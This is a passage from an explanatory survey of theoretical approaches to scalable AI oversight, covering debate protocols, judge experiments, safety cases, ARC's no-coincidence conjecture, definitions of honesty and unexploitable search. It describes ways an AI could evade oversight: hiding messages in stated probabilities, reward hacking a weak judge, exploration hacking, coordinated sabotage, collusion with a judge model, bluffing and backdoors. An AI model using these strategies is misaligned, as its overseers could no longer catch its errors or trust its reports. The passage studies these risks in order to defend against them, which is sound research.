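Suppose each person has an independent 20% chance of answering a question wrong. The majority of 11 people will then be wrong about 1% of the time. But if 80% of people share a mistaken intuition about the question, the majority of 11 will be wrong about 99% of the time, and asking more people will make a wrong majority even more likely.

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training and worry only about systematic ones. That is reasonable as long as the verdicts are still right more often than not. In one of Lechner and colleagues' examples, randomly chosen arguments lead the judge to the right verdict three-quarters of the time, so debaters can learn the answer by following the majority of verdicts. If the judge is also wrong in a random third of the debates, the verdict is right in only two-thirds of three-quarters of them, which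 is half. Debaters then can't learn the answer from the verdicts, however long they train.

More sampling can't correct a systematic error, so the protocol has to avoid relying on the questions that people get wrong. Irving suggests a way to do this in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob gets an extra power:

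1. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he will overrule the human judge. They may make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, weighted by how often each one occurs.
2. If the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on an ε-fraction of questions, wherever they are. Bob's set of claimed errors may be far too large to write down, so Irving would let a saved copy of Bob say whether a given question belongs to it. The judge can ask this copy about randomly drawn questions to check that it doesn't claim too many.

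The difficulty is that ε depends on how often each question occurs, and training debaters changes that. People may be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally receive, but a dishonest debater gains by steering every debate towards the ones people get wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation pressure similarly concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Developers could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe those questions, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

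Bob may also have too much power. A commenter on Irving's post pointed out that the answers relevant to one question may be a tiny fraction of all answers. For instance, all the possible questions about one city's housing policy surely make up less than a thousandth of the questions people answer. Bob could overrule the answers to all of them, and Alice could then prove nothing about the policy.

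Another commenter asked how anyone could find the right value of ε without knowing the true answers. One suggestion was to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger teams of experts who have more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it slightly. The second method wouldn't reveal how often people are wrong, because it would set ε by whether the system makes progress.

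The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues give a person questioning an AI also depends on a limit on human error. Suppose a check that is done correctly passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person does it correctly with probability at least c. A false claim then passes with probability at most:

> 1 − c(1 − q)

For example, if q is 0.5 and c is 0.9, a false claim passes a check with probability at most 0.55, so the person needs six passed checks instead of five to bring the risk of accepting it below 5%.

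The checks don't have to be independent, but c must hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the AI has found the explanation this person is most likely to misread. If the person always misreads it, c is zero and passing the check is no evidence. The guarantee therefore depends on ruling out severe systematic errors in some other way.

### Truthful debaters who mislead

A debate can go wrong even if neither side ever says anything false. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simple game in which the debaters can only reveal true facts. Each debater reveals N facts, and the judge updates its beliefs correctly on each one but ignores the fact that the debaters chose what to reveal. If the answer depends on at most N facts, the truth wins, because either debater can reveal everything relevant. If it depends on just one more,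 the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey identify three kinds of question that cause trouble:

- One side may need more room than the other. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its cables are sound, and the judge starts out thinking that each cable is as likely as not to be sound. After Alice has shown that ten are sound, the judge still gives the bridge only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being safe. Bob merely has to avoid mentioning the cables.
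- Each new fact may reverse the conclusion, as when the question is whether an even number of switches are on. The judge then learns nothing until the last switch.
- An objection may take one turn to raise and several to answer, so a debater can stall until the judge runs out of patience.

Debates are easier when the facts are independent pieces of evidence that add up. Each side presents its strongest arguments first, and the only error comes from evidence that neither side had time to present. That error can still be large enough to change the winner. Suppose Alaska has three advantages worth two points each and Bali has 20 worth one point each. After three arguments on each side, Alaska leads six points to three, although Bali would win 20 to six if all the evidence were presented. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes the result much,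 the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

In these cases the judge reaches the wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what a debater can do while the verdict stays right. The version of debate for uncertain judgements has to tolerate small errors in the probabilities Alice states, and she can use that tolerance to convey something else. In one of the paper's examples, Alice's arguments about whether a bridge is unsafe also hint that the owner neglected its maintenance.

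Holland and colleagues calculate how much information Alice could convey by moving every probability slightly up or down. Even for the least sensitive computations, she has to keep the shift below about 0.04 percentage points to be sure her chance of winning hardly changes. With shifts this small, a single step reveals almost nothing. But the information grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift, so a debate of several million steps could make her message clear.

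Their remedy still requires Alice to be roughly right at each step, but adds that her errors must roughly cancel out over any stretch of W steps. Bob may challenge her if the errors are consistently biased in one direction, and the permitted average bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. Over 10,000 steps, this test is 100 times stricter than the single-step test. Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when she defends a true claim with unbiased estimates, but less than 1% of the time when her estimates have a consistent bias large enough for the test to detect. The judge must do more work because a challenge now covers W steps instead of one.

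None of this shows that lying wins. But the new condition detects only a consistent bias in the numbers, and a debater can convey extra information without one by choosing which true statements to make. If the judge asks for one example of a corroded bolt, Alice can pick the bolt that most suggests neglect. How much this matters depends on who reads the debate. A hint about maintenance is probably harmless, but a message that only another AI system understands might not be.

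### Experiments with weak judges

Irving and colleagues ran the first debate experiment in 2018. Their judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters, who could see the whole image, argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. In this simple case, competition brought out useful evidence for a judge that lacked information.

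*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises later studies, which used long reading passages. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that for judges who could not see the passage, debate helped more than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues found the same with language models in 2024. But the advantage weakened when the judge could read the passage too, and Kenton and colleagues found only small gains in mathematics, coding and logic that year. Much of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting text that the judge couldn't see.

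Elasky and colleagues removed that advantage by showing the judge the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with known answers. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the proposer. The scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything.

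| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

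Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, although a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. These three also approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the successes and the failures. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. In the transcripts they reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16–31% when it had one. They acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both factors before relying on debate.

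None of these experiments trained debaters with the weak judge's verdicts, so they don't address the learning problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as a fixed judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

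Opposed debaters can therefore learn from a fallible judge, at least for a while and on this task. However, when Kenton and colleagues did not limit the length of criticisms, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. They solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit also stops a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. They think that training debaters without any such restriction will probably teach them to exploit the judge.

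*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people chose the right one of two statements 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before. A single adviser didn't help. This is encouraging evidence that debate can correct a shared misconception, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

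Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. Their statistical test gives a p-value of 1.0, so the data don't support that claim. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, brought accuracy to 65.3%. But when panels of similar judges discussed the question, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority, so discussion may strengthen a systematic error.

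Debaters can also deliberately appeal to judges' biases. Among the debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) for which judges explained their verdicts in writing, there were 196 in which one debater used a biased argument. Judges sided with that debater in 121 of these (62%). Judges tended to do better when they relied on physical evidence, though the sample was small.

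### Why no experiment tests the PSPACE claim

The PSPACE theorem concerns families of problems that grow without limit, and it assumes debaters who always find the best move. The experiments used fixed sets of questions and whatever strategies the models had. In the early experiments, the judge's disadvantage was mostly a lack of information. In the later ones, the judge was a less capable solver or knew less about the subject, but the questions still didn't require a long series of moves and replies. For example, a single failing input shows that a program is wrong, so one criticism can settle the matter.

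In the theory, longer debates can settle harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues found that everything after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. This is probably because one criticism was enough for the task, so a rebuttal had nothing to add. If so, the result need not count against the theorem. Kenton and colleagues did find that an extra round could make up for an even weaker judge, but it helped the judge with the same problems rather than with a harder class of problems.

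A closer test would use quantified-formula games with more and more variables. A computer can solve moderately large games, and the judge would only have to check whether the final formula is true. Researchers could then measure how quickly trained debaters start to miss winning moves as the games get longer. Even this would test only the training, since the theorem is already proved.

### What a theorem contributes to a safety case

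A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate, run it for perhaps 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, and keep retraining it while it is in use. The argument has four main claims, and theorems can support only parts of them:

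| Claim | What a theorem could show | What else developers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Training has produced debaters that play almost as well as possible | Such debaters exist and don't need unrealistic computing power | Signs that training has settled down, and evidence that the model isn't hiding better strategies |
| Debaters this good give wrong answers only rarely | A debate has nearly the same outcome as one that explores every possible argument | Evidence that exploring every argument would lead to the truth, and that the judges have no serious systematic errors |
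| The error rate stays low while the agent is in use | Continued training limits the total loss, if the feedback is right | Checks that the retraining is frequent enough and works as intended |
| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | Nothing about debate itself | An analysis of what the agent could do from inside the data centre |

The largest gap is in the first row. A model might withhold certain good counterarguments during training so that training never reinforces them, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. They have several ideas for detecting it but no reliable method.

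For the second row, they propose trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. But people may judge mathematics well and research proposals badly. In practice, a model would also stand in for the human judges most of the time, so developers would need evidence that it imitates them accurately and isn't colluding with the agent.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make a strong argument of this kind yet. Even a complete one would cover only settings where a few errors are tolerable. If 0.1% of an agent's 10,000 actions are bad, it takes ten bad actions. Because nobody knows which errors the judges will miss, Buhl and colleagues assume the agent takes its bad actions where they will do the most damage. The developers would then have to show that ten coordinated acts of sabotage could not cause a catastrophe. Whether they could depends on the company's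 security and on how it uses the research.

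## Which oversight problems have a faithful formal version

A theorem can support a safety case only if the formal problem it covers is close enough to what the developers need to know. The table shows the results of applying both checks to seven oversight problems.

| Informal question | Best formal version | What it keeps | What it loses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical proof correct? | Does Lean's kernel accept it as a proof of this formal statement? | Whether the stated theorem holds | Whether the proof helps anyone understand the theorem | Faithful, once someone has read the statement |
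| Does this code meet its written specification? | Is there a proof that the program satisfies a formal specification on every input? | Every input, including those nobody tested | Anything the specification omits | Faithful if the formal and written specifications agree |
| Is this reported bug real? | Does the program break a stated rule on this input? | Evidence that anyone can reproduce | How serious the bug is | Faithful if people can run the program safely and recognise the misbehaviour |
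| Is this long document sound? | Do randomly chosen entries in the AI's record match a person's judgement? | Faults spread over many passages | A single ruinous passage, or two that conflict | Faithful if no few passages decide the verdict |
| Is this plan good? | Does the plan win a game of moves and replies that a person judges? | Opponents' reactions | What "good" means, and facts that no player knows | Partial |
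| Is this research proposal worth funding? | Would a panel following a fixed procedure approve it? | The panel's standards | Whether the research would succeed | None yet |
| Is this AI honest? | Can a small circuit tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones? | Lies about things the AI knows | Bluffing, and misleading truths | None yet |

Oversight of mathematics has the most faithful formal version because people can check a result without knowing how the AI found it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge used Claude in July 2026 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials. Checking a counterexample like this takes only algebra.

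Checking code has a faithful formal version only if the terms in the specification are defined. A proof can cover a rule to refuse payments above £500, but not a rule to refuse "suspicious" ones. For documents, the condition is that the conclusion must be robust. This condition comes from the single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues, in which the number of checks doesn't grow with the length of the document.

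The formal version of judging a plan works well when a debate narrows the dispute to a question of fact. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one AI submits a large code change and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one call to a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can look up which version the company runs in a minute, without understanding the rest of the change.

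Plans have a partly faithful formal version, because people can often define some way for a plan to fail, such as an attacker reading the customer database. But a debate about a housing plan may come down to whether a rent increase is fair, and then the formal version returns only the judge's opinion. A panel's approval of a research proposal would also establish only the panel's opinion, because nobody yet knows what the experiments will find.

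Researchers are trying to find better formal versions of several of these problems and of the question of whether an AI system has hidden behaviour that appears only in particular circumstances.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains their confidence by the principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. By this principle, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, there would be a reason. The reason could be a proof or a heuristic argument, which makes a claim plausible by estimating, for example by treating two quantities as unrelated when nobody knows of a connection.

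In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) applies the idea to circuits, proposing that if a circuit behaves surprisingly, a short argument explains why. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, turns this into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate's action can be undone. Such a circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits, and it is evasive if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of these inputs would give such an output on average. The chance that none would is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits are nevertheless evasive for an obvious reason.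 For example, a circuit that flips every bit always turns the zeros at the end of an input into ones.

> There is a polynomial-time checker V that takes a circuit and an advice string. For every evasive circuit, some polynomial-length advice makes V accept, but for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice does.

The advice is meant to describe whatever structure makes the circuit evasive. V may also accept some circuits that aren't evasive. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest has, by a rough estimate, a 37% chance of being evasive, so V has to count that structure as evidence of evasiveness even though most circuits with it are not evasive.

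Without this tolerance, the conjecture would be much less plausible. Given a formula on n bits, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged if the first n satisfy the formula and flips them otherwise. This circuit is evasive exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If V had to reject every circuit that isn't evasive, the conjecture would therefore be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false. The figure of 99% is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a weak version implies much stronger ones.

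A formal version can easily fail to capture the intended problem, as ARC's earlier attempts show. One concerned circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could handle those by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Another concerned networks with surprisingly many triangles (sets of three points that are all linked). According to a comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, that version was true for an uninteresting reason, because the setting was too simple.

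ARC hopes to apply the reasoning behind the conjecture to trained neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network does, so the network's structure should explain why. ARC doesn't require people to understand the explanation. A computer could use it to estimate, for example, the probability of a failure too rare to show up in tests.

A proof of the conjecture would show that every evasive circuit has short evidence, but it wouldn't provide a way to find that evidence, and V might accept advice that doesn't describe any recognisable structure. It also wouldn't cover trained networks, which are a different family of circuits. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that is evasive by chance. A more realistic goal is to find a particular checker that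 seems to work.

A refutation might lead ARC to give up its belief that networks are explainable in this sense, though the formal statement could also be false for some technical reason unrelated to explanations. One commenter argued that nobody could prove a counterexample, since a proof that the circuits in it are evasive could serve as the advice. The reply was that a refutation might show that every checker misses some circuit without identifying the circuit. The conjecture appears to still be open.

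Some readers doubt the principle. One argued that most mathematical truths have no better explanation than that someone checked them, such as the fact that an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps. ARC replies that such facts aren't surprising given how many there are. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true for no particular reason. But a circuit is so unlikely to be evasive that not even one should be evasive by chance. This is a good reply for evasive circuits, but it is less clear which facts about a trained network are surprising enough to need a reason.

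An explanation could also exist but be of little use. Another commenter asked whether an explanation could say that a network has memorised a compressed copy of its training data and fills in the gaps. If so, the conjecture's informal counterpart could be true of language models but rule out few dangers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the conjecture in 2023 and says its research programme depends at least partly on it. But when ARC published the statement, it had not worked directly on the conjecture for some time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal, adopted in 2025, of estimating a network's average behaviour more efficiently than by running it on random inputs.

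Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains the difference between sampling and ARC's kind of estimator with the question of what fraction of numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. If 60 of 100 checked numbers do, a sampler would estimate 60%. ARC's estimator treats the numbers as unrelated and evenly split by default, so the 100 results don't affect its estimate for the others, and its overall estimate stays almost exactly 50%. Its estimate for the unchecked numbers changes only if someone supplies an argument for changing it. This matters for oversight because a network that behaves well on every input people try may still behave badly on the rest.

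### Honesty without correctness

The theorems about debate concern correct answers, so they guarantee nothing when nobody can work out the correct answer to a question. A debate on such a question could end in any answer. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests aiming for honesty instead, so that the system at least gives its real best guess. This weaker target might also allow less stable arguments and more efficient protocols.

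The institute's "initial guess" at a definition is roughly this:

> No small circuit that can draw on the AI's own abilities is much better than chance at telling the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

Suppose an AI says that a drug is safe although it knows that the drug damages the liver. The AI fails the test because a circuit could use that knowledge to flag the answer as wrong. If nothing the AI can do would reveal the damage, its answer is an honest mistake and the AI passes.

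However, a sincere AI can fail. Suppose most of its mistakes come from the false belief that a certain painkiller is safe during pregnancy. A tiny circuit that detects the painkiller's name will pick out most of the AI's wrong answers. The definition requires only that such a circuit exists, so it doesn't matter that neither the AI nor anyone else knows to look for the name.

A dishonest AI can also satisfy the definition. Most people would say an AI is bluffing if it answers "yes" with complete confidence when it is only guessing, but it can satisfy the definition because there may be no circuit that distinguishes its correct guesses from its incorrect ones. An AI that chooses true statements to mislead also satisfies it, because it has no incorrect answers to detect. The definition covers lies about what the AI knows, which may be the most important kind for oversight, but it doesn't capture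 honesty in general.

In its May 2025 research agenda, UK AISI calls honesty "relatively easy to be precise about" compared with other aspects of alignment, but lists formally defining it as an open problem.

### When several pieces of evidence are really one

An honest debater can often strengthen a case by adding evidence, but only if the pieces of evidence don't share a weakness. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and each of three studies is four times as likely to report success if the drug works than if it doesn't. If the studies are independent and all report success, the odds that the drug works are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If all three analysed the same patients in the same way, they amount to one study, and the odds are only 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An AI could therefore mislead its overseers by presenting one study as three independent ones.

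Under the textbook definition, two pieces of evidence about a drug are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the drug works, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. This definition fits medical studies well, but it doesn't work for facts about a program or a number. A particular 50-digit number either is or isn't divisible by 9, and either is or isn't divisible by 3, so each fact has a probability of 0 or 1. The textbook formula then counts the two facts as independent, even though any number divisible by 9 is also divisible by 3.

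ARC's researchers use subjective probability, the odds that a clever gambler with limited computing power would give. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) traces their approach to a 2022 proposal by Christiano and colleagues to presume that two quantities are independent until someone gives an argument that they aren't.

That rule is risky when the evidence comes from an untrusted AI. Suppose an AI misreads a bank's refund policy and bases both a program and its 200 tests on the misreading. The program passes them all. If nobody notices the common source, the results count by default as 200 separate reasons to trust the program, and the AI may be the only one able to point out the mistake.

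The revised theorem for prover-estimator debate avoids the presumption, because its stability condition allows for any correlation between errors. But its guarantee is no stronger when the errors really are independent. Suppose 99 laboratories report on the same result, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion follows the majority. Stability guarantees only that the conclusion is wrong at most about 20% of the time. If the laboratories' errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a billion billion.

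UK AISI asks for a definition between these extremes and for ways to test whether it holds in a given field. It also asks whether debates could determine if two pieces of evidence are independent. Debate would help if the dependence leaves a trace that a debater can point to, such as a shared data set, but a shared misreading might not leave one.

### Choosing among equally acceptable answers

Suppose a thousand payment programs would all pass the bank's review. An AI with its own aims can satisfy the bank every time and still choose the program that suits it best. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) calls this the exploitable search problem. In the paper's example, an AI gives sound advice about which experiments to run but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked.

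Their formal version has a visible reward, which people can measure, and a secret objective. The problem is to design a game in which an AI that plays almost optimally earns nearly as much visible reward as before but can't also score well on the secret objective. An alternative version requires that the AI can't use its choices to pass on hidden information. They propose this game:

1. Bob secretly picks a test that labels some answers "evil".
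2. Alice, who hasn't seen the test, gives an answer.
3. If the test doesn't label her answer evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an answer with a similar visible reward that the test doesn't label evil.

If Alice has unlimited computing power, her best strategy is to choose uniformly at random among all the answers with a high visible reward. Pfau and Irving assume that every bad answer has a good one close to it with a similar reward, as when someone can remove a security hole without changing anything else. Under this assumption, at least half of Alice's answers will be good.

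Complexity theorists would normally force a random choice by hashing. They pick a random rule that only a tiny fraction of answers satisfy, and make it stricter until hardly any acceptable answers are left. But a program has an enormous number of trivial variants that differ only in spacing, comments or variable names. A model could keep rewording its preferred program until it passed, unless the rule were so strict that nobody could find an answer that satisfies it.

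Choosing at random is different from choosing well. If 300 of the thousand acceptable programs have a security hole, an AI that picks uniformly at random from the thousand gives the bank a faulty program 30% of the time. An AI that always picks the safest program does exactly what the bank wants without randomising.

One commenter thought this makes the proposal fail. The commenter argued that if Bob's tests are good at recognising evil, he can reverse one so that it labels good answers evil, and an Alice who would always have been good now does better by being bad half the time. A defender of the proposal replied that Bob would usually prefer narrower tests, and that answers which serve many bad purposes at once tend to lose visible reward. The defender also conceded that making bad answers rare requires a very strong assumption, which probably fails for backdoors in code.

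The objection doesn't rule out the more modest goal of preventing coordinated sabotage. If Alice can't choose which hole to leave, she will find it hard to make the holes in a hundred programs all serve the same purpose. That would help a company that can tolerate occasional faults, but not one that a single backdoor could ruin.

The commenter preferred penalising an AI for departing from what a skilled person would do next. This directly discourages strange choices, but it needs a continuing supply of human work and may hold the AI back where it is better than people.

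### Can theory help with a problem this vague?

UK AISI argues that experiments on current models may provide too little evidence about much more capable ones, and that complete formal verification may be unrealistic. It hopes for something in between called an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method will meet a specification given enough resources, such as training time and good human data. It also expects that breaking alignment into well-defined problems will let outside mathematicians contribute, and believes ten times as many theorists could work on the problems already known.

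The institute acknowledges that such guarantees are far off. Even a successful one would allow a small error rate. Learning theorists usually treat errors as random, but a capable AI might choose where to make them.

Irving and other researchers from the institute's alignment team have since founded Resolution, a non-profit, with colleagues from the research group Timaeus. It launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*). Its initial funding is $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

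Resolution seeks principled reasons to expect that an AI which behaves well in training and tests will also behave well where nobody can control the situation. It plans to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, not for neural networks themselves, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible. It also expects theory to make automated research more reliable, because people can filter out bad results by checking proofs, and says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But it concedes that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Checking a proof doesn't show whether its definition of honesty has left out bluffing.

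Irving's more specific argument for theory, made to 80,000 Hours, is that experiments on current models can't show how debates with hundreds of turns would go, because the models lose accuracy after a few turns. A theorist can model debaters capable of such long debates. Irving also pointed out that a Go program trained against a fixed, weak opponent learns habits that lose to a strong one. Methods that work while people can judge the results may likewise fail once people can't.

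When the interviewer mentioned the view that alignment is too poorly specified for theory, Irving replied that AI companies favour experiments because experiments have worked well for them. This explains the companies' choices but doesn't answer the objection. He came closer to answering it later, when he said he doesn't expect anyone to specify a superintelligent system's goals precisely, but hopes a rough target will be enough if training corrects errors along the way.

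The most direct sceptical argument comes from a commenter on UK AISI's agenda, who accepts that researchers can usefully formalise small notions. But some notions, the commenter argues, grow until they contain the whole alignment problem, and these are "too hard to formalize first and apply second". The commenter's example is systematic human error, since every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of a person. For such notions, the commenter thinks researchers should study how to build concepts up safely or obtain them from systems that have learned them. Image recognition supports this view, since systems learned to recognise cats without anyone first having to define one.

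Irving answered that his protocol for systematic error needs only a limit on how often people are wrong, not a model of why, though he acknowledged that this is still a big assumption.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written from inside a theory group, also supports the sceptics. ARC's plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores an AI's actions as good or bad. The piece describes this as the most neglected part of the plan and doubts that any concise set of rules captures morality. ARC also hopes to recognise when a model's answer looks good for the wrong reasons, but nobody has yet formulated this as a well-defined conjecture.

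The sceptics are probably right that nobody will define "good" first and then train an AI to match the definition. But their alternative needs reliable labels, which people can't provide for the work of an AI more capable than they are.

Theory has a better record on narrower questions. Barnes's experiments uncovered obfuscated arguments, but experiments alone could not have shown that no better set of rules would fix them. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound that limits what any set of rules can achieve while human judgement remains a black box, and their proof didn't need a definition of "good".
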